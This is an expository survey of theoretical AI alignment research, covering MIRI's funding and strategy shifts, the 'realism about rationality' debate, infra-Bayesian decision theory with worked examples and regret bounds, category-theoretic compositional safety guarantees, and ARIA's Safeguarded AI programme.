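In October 2017, a few months after Dewey's essay, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found a comparable researcher who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so a large one to MIRI would no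 longer look like a special endorsement.

The review changed Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI's ability more than its opinion of the agenda. After weighing its advisers' arguments, Open Philanthropy remained sceptical that the research was valuable, but it had better reason to think there was a small chance that the research was very valuable. Open Philanthropy (2019) granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, and its view of the arguments for and against was much the same as before.

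### Is there a theory of reasoning to find?

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, thought the dispute came partly from an unstated assumption. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, he introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a short definition and obeys exact laws. Fitness is also useful, but it depends on so many details of an organism and its surroundings that nobody expects a short formula to predict how a particular animal will do. If reasoning is like fitness, a theory of ideal reasoners may explain little about any actual AI.

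Ngo later restated the question as how much we can learn about the systems we are worried about from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence. The many consequences of the logical induction criterion give realists some support, but most of them hold only in the limit, so they don't answer the restated question.

One critic replied that the disagreement was not really about realism, since giving up realism altogether would hardly change their view of MIRI's research. Another commenter compared the realists to early astronomers who insisted that planets move in circles, and who were right to look for a simple rule even though they chose the wrong one.

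*Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux in the "realism about rationality" debate* (2020) distinguished between reasons for doing the research. Building an agent from a precise theory requires exact equations, but making people less confused about ideas like logical uncertainty, so that they can recognise and explain safety problems, does not. Ngo's doubt is therefore much more damaging to the goal of building such an agent than to the goal of reducing confusion, which is closer to what Soares and Yudkowsky had described in 2016.

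Ngo has since changed his mind and now holds a view very close to the one he criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* (2026), he described the principles of agency as "scale-free", meaning that economics, sociology and politics can contribute to technical alignment and vice versa. He has also become critical of the main alternative, which is to do safety research close to cutting-edge machine learning. Open Philanthropy's staff had supposed in 2016 that this approach works best. His *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) argues that "pragmatic" alignment research of this sort helped the three leading AI companies push towards more powerful systems in the name of safety. If he is right, the reviewers overlooked a harm of working close to machine learning, though this would not make MIRI's theorems any more useful.

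### Secrecy, then policy

MIRI had begun to change direction before the reviews came out. MIRI (2016) announced in its May newsletter that half its team would work on specifying goals and guarding against errors in advanced systems inspired by neural networks. In 2017 it started another line of research, which aimed to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand than systems produced by gradient descent. Soares described this work publicly in November 2018. MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them, partly because they might help others build dangerous AI faster.

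Soares called the common purpose of all this work "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700. The comparison suits MIRI's older papers well, but outsiders could not judge whether unpublished research had made anyone less confused.

In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. The statement was about this newer, mostly private research, though it is sometimes taken as an admission that the logic-based programme failed. Garrabrant, Demski and others had continued to work on agent foundations alongside the newer research, and much of their work was public.

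In January 2024, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and wanted governments to agree on an international halt to the development of AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case to the general public in a book in September 2025. MIRI had accepted a version of the advisers' 2016 objection about timing, but drew a different conclusion because it had no more confidence in alignment methods based on machine learning.

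The agent-foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI in 2024. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, later founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which works on human genetic enhancement. Demski was still working on trust between agents in 2025. Critch had moved years earlier to a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Kosoy, whose work on approximate prediction was among the five results MIRI submitted in 2016, developed her own programme.

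## 2020–2026: infra-Bayesianism and learning when no hypothesis is true

Kosoy thinks non-realizability is unavoidable for an AI that acts in the real world. In August 2020 she and Alex Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, proposed an alternative to Bayesian reasoning in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They wanted guarantees for a learner that can describe some regularities of its world but not all of it.

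### Why a learner cannot model its whole world

A classical theorem guarantees that a learner that keeps to one policy will eventually predict well if its prior has a grain of truth. Otherwise, its predictions may never become good. Brittany Gelb gives an example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025). A coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. The learner assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely, so after $n$ tosses with $h$ heads it gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. After 15 tosses it has seen ten tails and puts the chance of tails at about 65%, just before sixteen heads in a row. Because the runs keep doubling in length, the learner repeats this mistake for longer each time.

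Adding hypotheses does not solve the problem, because an AI has to compute with all of them. Each must therefore be simpler than the AI itself, so none can exactly describe a world that contains the AI. Other agents cause the same difficulty. If Omega, an imaginary perfect predictor, has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob cannot have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would include a perfect model of Bob himself. Kosoy told Filan that Bayesian agents hold "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

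One reader of Gelb's post objected that learning does not always require simulation. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every two points are connected, or the size of the largest group in which no two are. Both are hard to compute in general. But a learner that can choose the network can tell which function it is by picking one where every two points are connected. Kosoy replied that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

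### Credal sets and the worst case

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. For a single coin toss it is just an interval, such as a probability of heads between 40% and 60%. An agent with credal set $K$ takes the action with the best worst case:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{\mu \in K} \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}[r(a,o)],$$

where $r(a,o)$ is the reward for action $a$ and outcome $o$.

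*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis at the Hebrew University, illustrates the rule with Ellsberg's paradox. One urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains them in unknown proportions. People typically pay more for a bet on either colour from the first urn than from the second. No single probability of red explains this, because if each bet pays $100, the values of the red and black bets must add up to $100 for both urns. An agent whose credal set puts the probability of red in the second urn between 40% and 60% values each bet there at $40 and each bet on the first urn at $50.

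Credal sets can also express partial knowledge of a complicated world. For example, one hypothesis about an infinite string of bits is that every even-numbered bit is zero. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that gives this pattern probability 1, whatever it predicts about the odd-numbered bits, which may not even be computable. A Bayesian who averaged these distributions would have to make predictions about the odd-numbered bits too.

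An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many such sets. It evaluates a policy by finding the policy's worst-case value within each set and averaging these values using the prior. If the true world lies in one of the sets, the agent may be able to learn this and exploit it.

Gelb shows how this protects an agent from a predictor, Omega. Omega asks one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The agent can refuse to bet, or it can answer, gaining $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who assumes that Omega's choice of question is independent of the answers expects to gain 5 cents, and bets. But Omega can predict both the answers and the bets, so it asks a question the Bayesian will get wrong whenever there is one. The Bayesian is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An infra-Bayesian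 agent whose credal set allows for every way of choosing the question refuses to bet.

### The constant term

The worst-case rule causes trouble when new evidence arrives, as an example from Appel and Kosoy's introduction shows. An agent watches a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It might be in either of two environments, and it has no probabilities for them:

- **Copy.** The agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
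- **Reverse Heads.** If the coin lands tails, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in Copy and makes no difference in Reverse Heads. It still has to plan what to say when the coin lands heads. The table gives its expected reward before the toss.

| Plan if the coin lands heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
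|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

An agent that cannot randomise should therefore plan to say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment in the ordinary way. Either answer now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. Its decisions are not dynamically consistent, which means planning ahead and deciding later can give different results.

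Appel and Kosoy's solution is to remember how much the agent expected from the branch that did not happen. They replace each distribution $\mu$ with a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, which values a reward function $f$ at $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. When the agent observes an event $L$, the pair changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu 1_L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-1_L)f]\big).$$

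Here $1_L$ is 1 if $L$ happened and 0 otherwise. The first part keeps only the histories that fit the observation, at their original probability. The constant $b$ increases by the expected reward from the histories that the observation ruled out. After the coin lands heads, $b$ is 0.5 for Copy and 0.25 for Reverse Heads, and the remaining rewards count at half weight. The agent then calculates the same values as in the table and says "tails" as planned. A final rescaling changes all the values in the same way, so it does not affect the choice.

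Unlike Bayes's rule, this update depends on the agent's goals and on what it would have done if things had turned out differently. If the set contains only one pair, the constant is the same for every action and the update reduces to Bayes's rule.

The update rule, like credal sets, has a precedent in economics. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published an equivalent rule in 1993. Appel and Kosoy then asked what a reinforcement learner with such beliefs could be guaranteed to achieve, which also led them to study agents that face a predictor.

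### Newcomb's problem with numbers

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor called Omega has already put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the choice cannot change what is in the boxes, and agents that follow this advice leave with $1,000.

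In reinforcement learning, a hypothesis normally describes which observations follow which actions, so it cannot directly represent Omega predicting the agent's policy. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead consider one environment for each prediction and assume the worst of them. This alone still leads it to take both boxes, as the first two rows of the table show. Appel and Kosoy also stipulate that if the agent ever acts against the prediction, it enters "Nirvana" and receives infinite reward.

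| Choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, without Nirvana | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Both boxes, without Nirvana | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One box, with Nirvana | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes, with Nirvana | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A false prediction can now never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if Omega predicts correctly, and it takes one box. Omega's predictions never fail, so the agent's experience never contradicts the stipulation.

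Kosoy told Filan that the infinite reward was originally ad hoc. She and Appel later found a more natural version, in which a false prediction is a contradiction and so has an empty set of possible outcomes. The minimum over an empty set is infinite, so the reward is still infinite. Gelb (2025), in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, develops a version where a contradiction can remove part of the probability instead of all of it. She studies agents that meet the same problem repeatedly, and shows that an agent with the right hypothesis must converge to taking one box to achieve low regret.

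Evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world, also recommends taking one box, but it differs from infra-Bayesianism in a problem called counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Agents that pay make $4,950 on average, but causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing once the coin has landed heads. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because the constant term still contains what it expected from tails.

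The method fails in one version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the second only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take that box alone. If Omega leaves the box empty, nothing tests its prediction about a full one, so the agent cannot rule out this outcome. The basic theory requires pseudocausality, which means that what happens must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. The agent can avoid the problem by occasionally acting at random, but Kosoy told Filan that she found this solution a little hacky.

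Standard reinforcement learning also has trouble with predictors. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows that agents that learn the values of actions can converge only to "ratifiable" policies, where every action chosen is optimal given the policy. In some problems, such agents never reach an optimal policy.

### What a regret bound promises

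Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best reward that the agent could guarantee if it knew which hypothesis was true. For a hypothesis $M$, let $V_M$ be the best worst-case reward per round. The regret of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T) = \max_{\theta \models M}\Big(T\,V_M - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\Big),$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all environments consistent with $M$, including ones that react to the agent's earlier actions. If regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The agent may still do much worse than the best action in hindsight. But the bound applies to every true hypothesis at once, so in the long run the agent gets roughly what the most favourable of them guarantees, or more.

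Kosoy's thesis proves such bounds for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown rewards. In one example, the agent sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed number of leisure trips on average, but they divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, and may suddenly change their habits when a light gets too slow. Ordinary bandit theory assumes that each setting of the lights has a fixed distribution of results. Adversarial bandit theory drops this assumption, but with infinitely many settings it requires the reward to vary smoothly from one to the next. Kosoy assumes only that the credal set varies in a regular way, and her algorithm's regret over $N$ days is $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{N})$, where $\tilde{O}$ omits logarithmic factors.

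*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) generalises this by defining a coefficient that measures how much regret an agent must risk against hypotheses it cannot yet distinguish from its current predictions. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of the permitted prediction error, and the agent can learn to predict well enough, its regret grows at most as fast as $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. No algorithm can achieve such a bound if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of that error.

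The predictions come from a market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy took partly from logical induction. Each hypothesis has its own bettor, which makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. Another bettor, a pessimistic one, makes money when the market's predictions of reward are too high. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. Therefore no bettor can keep winning, which limits both kinds of error.

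Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two cases:

- **Linear bandits.** The regret bound in Kosoy's thesis grew with the square of the number of dimensions $Z$ needed to describe the hypotheses. The new bound grows in proportion to $Z$.
- **Episodes with several steps.** Each episode has $H$ steps, $S$ possible states and $A$ actions, and the agent knows neither the transitions nor how far they can vary. Regret over $T$ episodes is $\tilde{O}(H\sqrt{S^3AT})$, compared with an earlier bound of $\tilde{O}(H^2S^{1/3}A^{1/3}T^{2/3})$.

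Over a million episodes, the factor that depends on $T$ falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The new bound depends more heavily on the number of states, so it is better only when there are enough episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one could achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$.

### The wider agenda, and physicalism

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at mathematical guarantees about how an AI will behave over time in a world it does not fully know. Infra-Bayesianism provides the hypotheses for such guarantees. She hopes to apply it to agents that improve themselves and agents that have to predict each other. Reflective oracles already allow mutual prediction, but she told Filan they are fragile because the agents must agree in advance on the kind of oracle and the prior. She also proposed giving an agent a computer that it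 treats as part of its environment. The agent could learn mathematical facts by running programs, which would connect the theory to logical uncertainty.

The agenda also covers what an agent values. A standard reinforcement learner's reward depends on its own actions and observations, but people also care about things they will never observe. In November 2021 Kosoy, again with Appel, published infra-Bayesian physicalism. Its hypotheses describe the physical world and the results of computations, so an agent can have preferences about which programs the universe runs. Kosoy discusses the approach in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). David Matolcsi argued in 2023 that infra-Bayesian physicalism leads to a "monotonicity principle", roughly that an agent can never prefer that a computation not run. He considered this a problem because one might want to prevent a computation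 that involves suffering. Marcus Ogren proposed a version without the principle in 2025.

### The first working agents

Almost six years after the first posts, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues described what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). The fifteen authors worked in a mentoring programme called SPAR, and a workshop at a reinforcement-learning conference accepted the paper. Their agents use small, finite sets of hypotheses and contain no neural networks. Their code stores only the corner points of each set of pairs, which is enough because the update is linear and never creates new corners.

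Their first test checked the code. With only one pair, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits. In the second test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of these chose the first arm. They acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led a Bayesian agent to choose the second arm.

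They also tested Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. The agent took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, which is optimal. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test was a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The reported figures imply that this chance is 1% per pull, over about 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to the safe and risky worlds, but has an ordinary prior over which arm is better. The Bayesian agents either choose the best arm by their current beliefs ("greedy")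 or use Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true.

| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
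| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. Even the badly wrong prior gave the risky world a 1% chance, so this test is about bad priors rather than the non-realizability that motivated the theory. The prior also had to be very wrong, because at these payoffs a greedy Bayesian agent that knew which arm had the higher payoff would avoid that arm if it gave the risky world a probability above about 4%. Comparing the infra-Bayesian agent with existing robust reinforcement learning methods, which also plan for the worst case, would have been a harder test.

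### Pessimism and computing cost

An infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and still weighs the hypotheses by their probabilities, which helps keep worst-case planning from making it too cautious to be useful. For example, the possibility of an unavoidable meteor strike that destroys everything doesn't affect the agent's decisions, because that possibility lowers the value of every action equally. Kosoy and Appel also point out that an agent does better than its guarantee when the world is not hostile.

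The trap experiment shows when this defence is not enough. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, equal to the regret from choosing the worse arm 99 times. It was this cautious because its designers gave it no probabilities for the safe and risky worlds. A designer has to decide which uncertainties get probabilities, and a poor decision can do as much harm as a poor prior.

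The computation required is a bigger obstacle to using the theory. Kosoy acknowledges in her thesis that the computational complexity of learning in her setting still needs study. She told Filan that a logic built from operations on credal sets might be easier to compute with than classical logic, but that she had not proved this. Aryal and colleagues leave continuous states and large classes of hypotheses to future work.

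### Paying for explanations

The theory was also hard to learn. The 2020 introduction warned readers that they could not read the sequence in one sitting, and it now carries a note advising beginners to start elsewhere because its notation is obsolete. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page shows many efforts to explain the theory. A post in March 2022 offered a job helping to communicate it, and a beginners' video series and a set of exercises followed that September. In March 2023 John Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory. Other readers wrote at least half a dozen explanations, one about 12,000 words long. Matolcsi wrote a non-technical introduction and a "mostly critical" review.

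This shows that people outside the programme were interested, but that many of them found the original posts unusable. Mathematicians elsewhere seem to have paid little attention. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* entry is a few sentences long and was last revised in May 2023.

Gelb's five-part *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, published between May and December 2025, is the most systematic introduction. MIRI commissioned the first part, and Gelb continued the work at CORAL, the research group that Appel belongs to. She begins with ordinary reinforcement learning and uses only credal sets until the last part, so readers can follow most of the theory without the constant term.

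Infra-Bayesianism is at step 2 on the scale of uptake, since Ogren and others have developed the theory but nobody appears to have applied it to a trained network. The 2026 implementation does not count as step 3 or 4 because its agents are not neural networks. The write-up cites two of Gelb's posts, so her introduction reached at least one group that went on to implement the theory.

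## 2020–2026: category theory as a basis for safety guarantees that compose

When engineers verify a large system, they usually prove something about each component, check how the components connect, and draw a conclusion about the whole. A property that can be verified this way is called compositional. Since about 2020, several groups have tried to use category theory to get compositional guarantees.

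A category consists of objects and morphisms, which are arrows from one object to another. In engineering, for example, the objects could be kinds of signal, such as a water level or a voltage, and the morphisms could be components that turn one kind into another. A component $f: A \to B$ followed by a component $g: B \to C$ gives a component $g \circ f: A \to C$. Connecting three components in a row gives the same result whichever neighbouring pair is connected first. Every object also has an identity morphism, which here is a wire that passes the signal on unchanged.

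A functor translates one category into another and respects composition:

$$F(g \circ f) = F(g) \circ F(f).$$

For safety, $F$ would ideally map each component to its proven guarantee. The equation would then mean that the guarantees for the parts determine the guarantee for the whole.

### How errors combine

Suppose a gauge measures the water level behind a dam to within 2 cm, and a controller uses the reading to set a gate's opening. For any reading, the controller's setting is within 1 cm of the one an ideal rule would give. Under the ideal rule, a difference of 1 cm in the reading changes the opening by at most 3 cm, so the rule has a sensitivity of 3. The gauge's error can therefore change the opening by up to 6 cm, and the controller's error can add at most 1 cm more, so the gate is at most 7 cm from where it should be.

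In general, each component needs two numbers, a sensitivity $L$ and an error bound $\varepsilon$. Two components in a row combine as follows:

$$(L_2, \varepsilon_2) \circ (L_1, \varepsilon_1) = (L_2 L_1,\; \varepsilon_2 + L_2\varepsilon_1).$$

A plain wire has the pair $(1, 0)$, and three components give the same result however they are grouped. The pairs therefore form a category with a single object, and replacing each component by its pair is a functor.

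A guarantee can compose correctly and still give a bound too loose to be useful. For ten components in a row, each with an error of 1, the total error is at most 10 if every sensitivity is 1, but the bound rises to 29,524 if every sensitivity is 3.

### Two safe parts that make an unsafe whole

Suppose one shop's pricing program always charges 30% more than a rival shop, and the rival's program always charges 1% less than the first shop. Together, the programs raise prices by a factor of 1.3 × 0.99 = 1.287 in every round, and after 20 rounds prices are more than 150 times as high. Testing either program alone would not reveal the problem, because against a competitor with a fixed price it settles on a sensible price at once.

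Assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1985, rules out such combinations. Each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. If the first program's assumption is that its rival charges at most \$10, its guarantee is a price of at most \$13. The rival's price could then be as high as \$12.87, which is above the assumed \$10, so the proof fails. It would succeed if the rival undercut the first program by 30%, because the rival's price would then be at most \$9.10.

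Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, put this method into categorical form. Their basic case is a Moore machine, which has a set of states, a function $v$ that gives the output in each state, and a function $u$ that gives the next state from the present state and an input. To certify a machine, one chooses a set of safe states $\varphi$, an assumption $\alpha$ and a guarantee $\gamma$, and proves that

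$$\varphi(s) \land \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)), \qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(v(s)).$$

A permitted input never takes the machine out of the safe states, and a safe state always gives a permitted output. The wiring needs a certificate too. The parts' guarantees, together with the assumptions about the outside world, must imply every part's assumption and the guarantee for the whole. If the parts and the wiring all pass, so does the assembled system.

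The argument is not circular even if the parts depend on each other in a loop, because a Moore machine's output depends only on its current state. If all the machines are in safe states, all their outputs meet the guarantees, so all the inputs meet the assumptions and the next states are also safe.

Category theory contributes the observation that the two conditions have the same form as the functions $u$ and $v$. A certified machine is therefore itself a Moore machine, in a category whose objects are sets with some elements marked as acceptable. This means the existing theory of how to connect machines also applies to their certificates. Capucci and Myers extend this to machines with random behaviour and, with some changes, to differential equations.

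### Cartesian frames

The earliest of these lines of work in alignment is about agents rather than machines. Garrabrant published the theory of Cartesian frames online in 2020, and a version for philosophers followed, by Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*. A Cartesian frame is a way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment. It consists of a set $A$ of actions, a set $E$ of states of the environment, and a function that gives the outcome $a \cdot e$ of each combination. One can write it as a table, as for this driver choosing a route, where the numbers show how much she likes each outcome:

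| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside road** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If she discovers a country road that is worth 6 in any weather, her table gains a row. A morphism from one frame to another consists of a function $g$ from the first agent's actions to the second's, and a function $h$ from the second environment's states to the first's, such that $a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$, where $\cdot$ gives the outcomes in the first frame and $\star$ gives those in the second. There is a morphism from the old table to the new one that leaves the two old roads and the weather unchanged. There is none in the other direction, because the old table has no row that is worth 6 in every weather.

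Mathematicians already knew Cartesian frames as Chu spaces. Garrabrant's contribution was to use them to describe how agents relate to one another. For example, a sales department can be a subagent of a company, and a person who has made a promise is a subagent of their earlier self, with fewer options. The 2021 paper suggests using the theory to ask which members of a group need to have the right values for the group to act well. The frames can express that question precisely, but composing two agents this way doesn't by itself show that the result is safe.

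### Games and learners as components

In category theory, a lens is a pair of functions, one sending something forwards and the other sending something back. Lenses occur in several other subjects, and Capucci and Myers use them for both machines and wiring. Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras applied the idea to supervised learning in *Backprop as Functor* (2017). Their learner computes an output, adjusts its own parameters, and sends a request back to the component before it. Lenses are a special case of learners, and learners are a special case of open games.

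An open game is a piece of a larger game, with moves going forwards and payoffs coming back. Open games can be placed side by side or connected in sequence. When two players who each maximise their own payoff play side by side, the combined game's solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021), Matteo Capucci and three co-authors treated games and learning as two kinds of controlled process, where the controller is a group of players in games and an optimiser such as gradient descent in learning. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) extended the approach to agents that interact repeatedly with an environment.

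This work has produced at least one new bound. Ghani (2025), in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory*, counts an action as approximately optimal if changing each payoff by at most $\varepsilon$ could make it exactly optimal. If the best action is worth 10 and another is worth 9, lowering the first and raising the second by 0.5 makes them equal, so the second is approximately optimal for $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

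Ghani proves that when two games with finitely many moves run side by side, the approximate equilibria of the combined game are exactly the combinations of approximate equilibria of the parts, with the same $\varepsilon$. He was surprised that the match was exact. The errors do not accumulate because he measures the distance between two pairs of payoffs by the larger of the two differences.

For games in sequence, he proves only that an approximate equilibrium of the whole consists of approximate equilibria of the parts. Assembling a system from parts requires the converse, which he thinks is unlikely to be provable. The first game's payoffs depend on the second game, and a small change to them may not correspond to any small change in the payoffs of the whole. Even the result he proves requires that the games never enlarge differences between payoffs when passing them back, which in the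 dam example means that every sensitivity must be at most 1.

An equilibrium can also be a bad outcome. Composing two maximisers in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives mutual defection, which the theory describes correctly but does not prevent.

### Neural-network architectures

*Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) proposed category theory as a general theory of neural-network architectures. Its six authors came from the company Symbolica AI, Google DeepMind and two universities. They observed that people describe networks either by the constraints they should satisfy or by the operations they perform, and that no existing theory connected the two descriptions well.

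They start from geometric deep learning, which derives architectures from symmetries. If an image shifts to the left, for example, a map of the objects in it should shift by the same amount. In symbols, $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$, and a function with this property is equivariant. The constraint determines part of the architecture. For an image with only two pixels, a linear layer has four weights, but if swapping the pixels must swap the outputs, its matrix has to be

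$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix},$$

so only two of the four weights are free.

Gavranović and colleagues replace symmetries with more general algebraic operations, such as adding an item to a list, because many steps of a computation, unlike symmetries, cannot be undone. In the list example, the constraint on the network is that its result for the longer list depends only on the new item and its result for the old list. A recurrent network works this way, reading a sequence one item at a time and updating a summary. The survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) likewise presents the approach as a generalisation of geometric deep learning.

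Equivariance constraints are compositional. If each layer is equivariant, so is the whole network, whatever weights training produces. But few safety properties have the form $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$. Gavranović and colleagues mention making a network ignore a protected characteristic such as race, which geometric methods can already do to some extent. They hope eventually to specify the kinds of argument a network may use to reach its conclusions, but they give no method for this. They support their case by deriving known architectures rather than by running experiments.

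### Safeguarded AI

By far the largest investment in this kind of mathematics is Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple's £59 million programme at ARIA. He and others set out the general approach, "guaranteed safe AI", in a paper in May 2024. It requires three things:

- **A world model.** This is a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings behave.
- **A specification.** It states which behaviour is acceptable, for instance by limiting how much more likely a harmful outcome may be than if the AI did nothing.
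- **A verifier.** The AI has to supply a proof certificate showing that its controller meets the specification in the world model, and a small trusted program checks it.

Suppose an AI trains a neural network to balance a power grid. Finding a certificate for the network may be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so people can rely on the checker without trusting the AI that found it. ARIA originally wanted to combine these parts into a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

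Category theory is relevant because a realistic world model mixes many kinds of mathematics. A power grid has continuous physics, discrete switches, random demand and perhaps a neural controller, and engineers describe these with different modelling languages. In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) describes "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" as the programme's bet for combining them all in one framework. The framework should also allow for uncertainty without definite probabilities, as infra-Bayesianism does.

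Innovate UK's notice calling for *Safeguarded AI* theory projects offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, with 10 to 16 awards expected. The theory page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* site now lists 22 projects, 15 active and 7 closed. Myers leads one at the Topos Institute's British branch, and Capucci leads one on specification languages. Sam Staton at Oxford works on categorical probability, and Fabio Zanasi in London and Pawel Sobocinski in Tallinn work on string diagrams, pictures that serve as exact formulas for connected systems. Some of the money went to mathematics outside category theory, including a project of Kosoy's that has since closed.

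The theorists' main task was to write a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates. Ammann still described such a definition as an aim in May 2026. Individual results have appeared, including Capucci and Myers's paper. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, an applied team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models, and is now working with industrial partners.

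The programme's scope changed considerably along the way:

| | Plan in 2024 | Thesis of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematical tools** | A language and platform for models, specifications and proofs | A broader open-source toolkit for many AI agents, with £18 million more |
| **Machine learning** | £18 million to develop AI that uses the tools | Cancelled |
| **Applications** | Physical systems under AI control | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |
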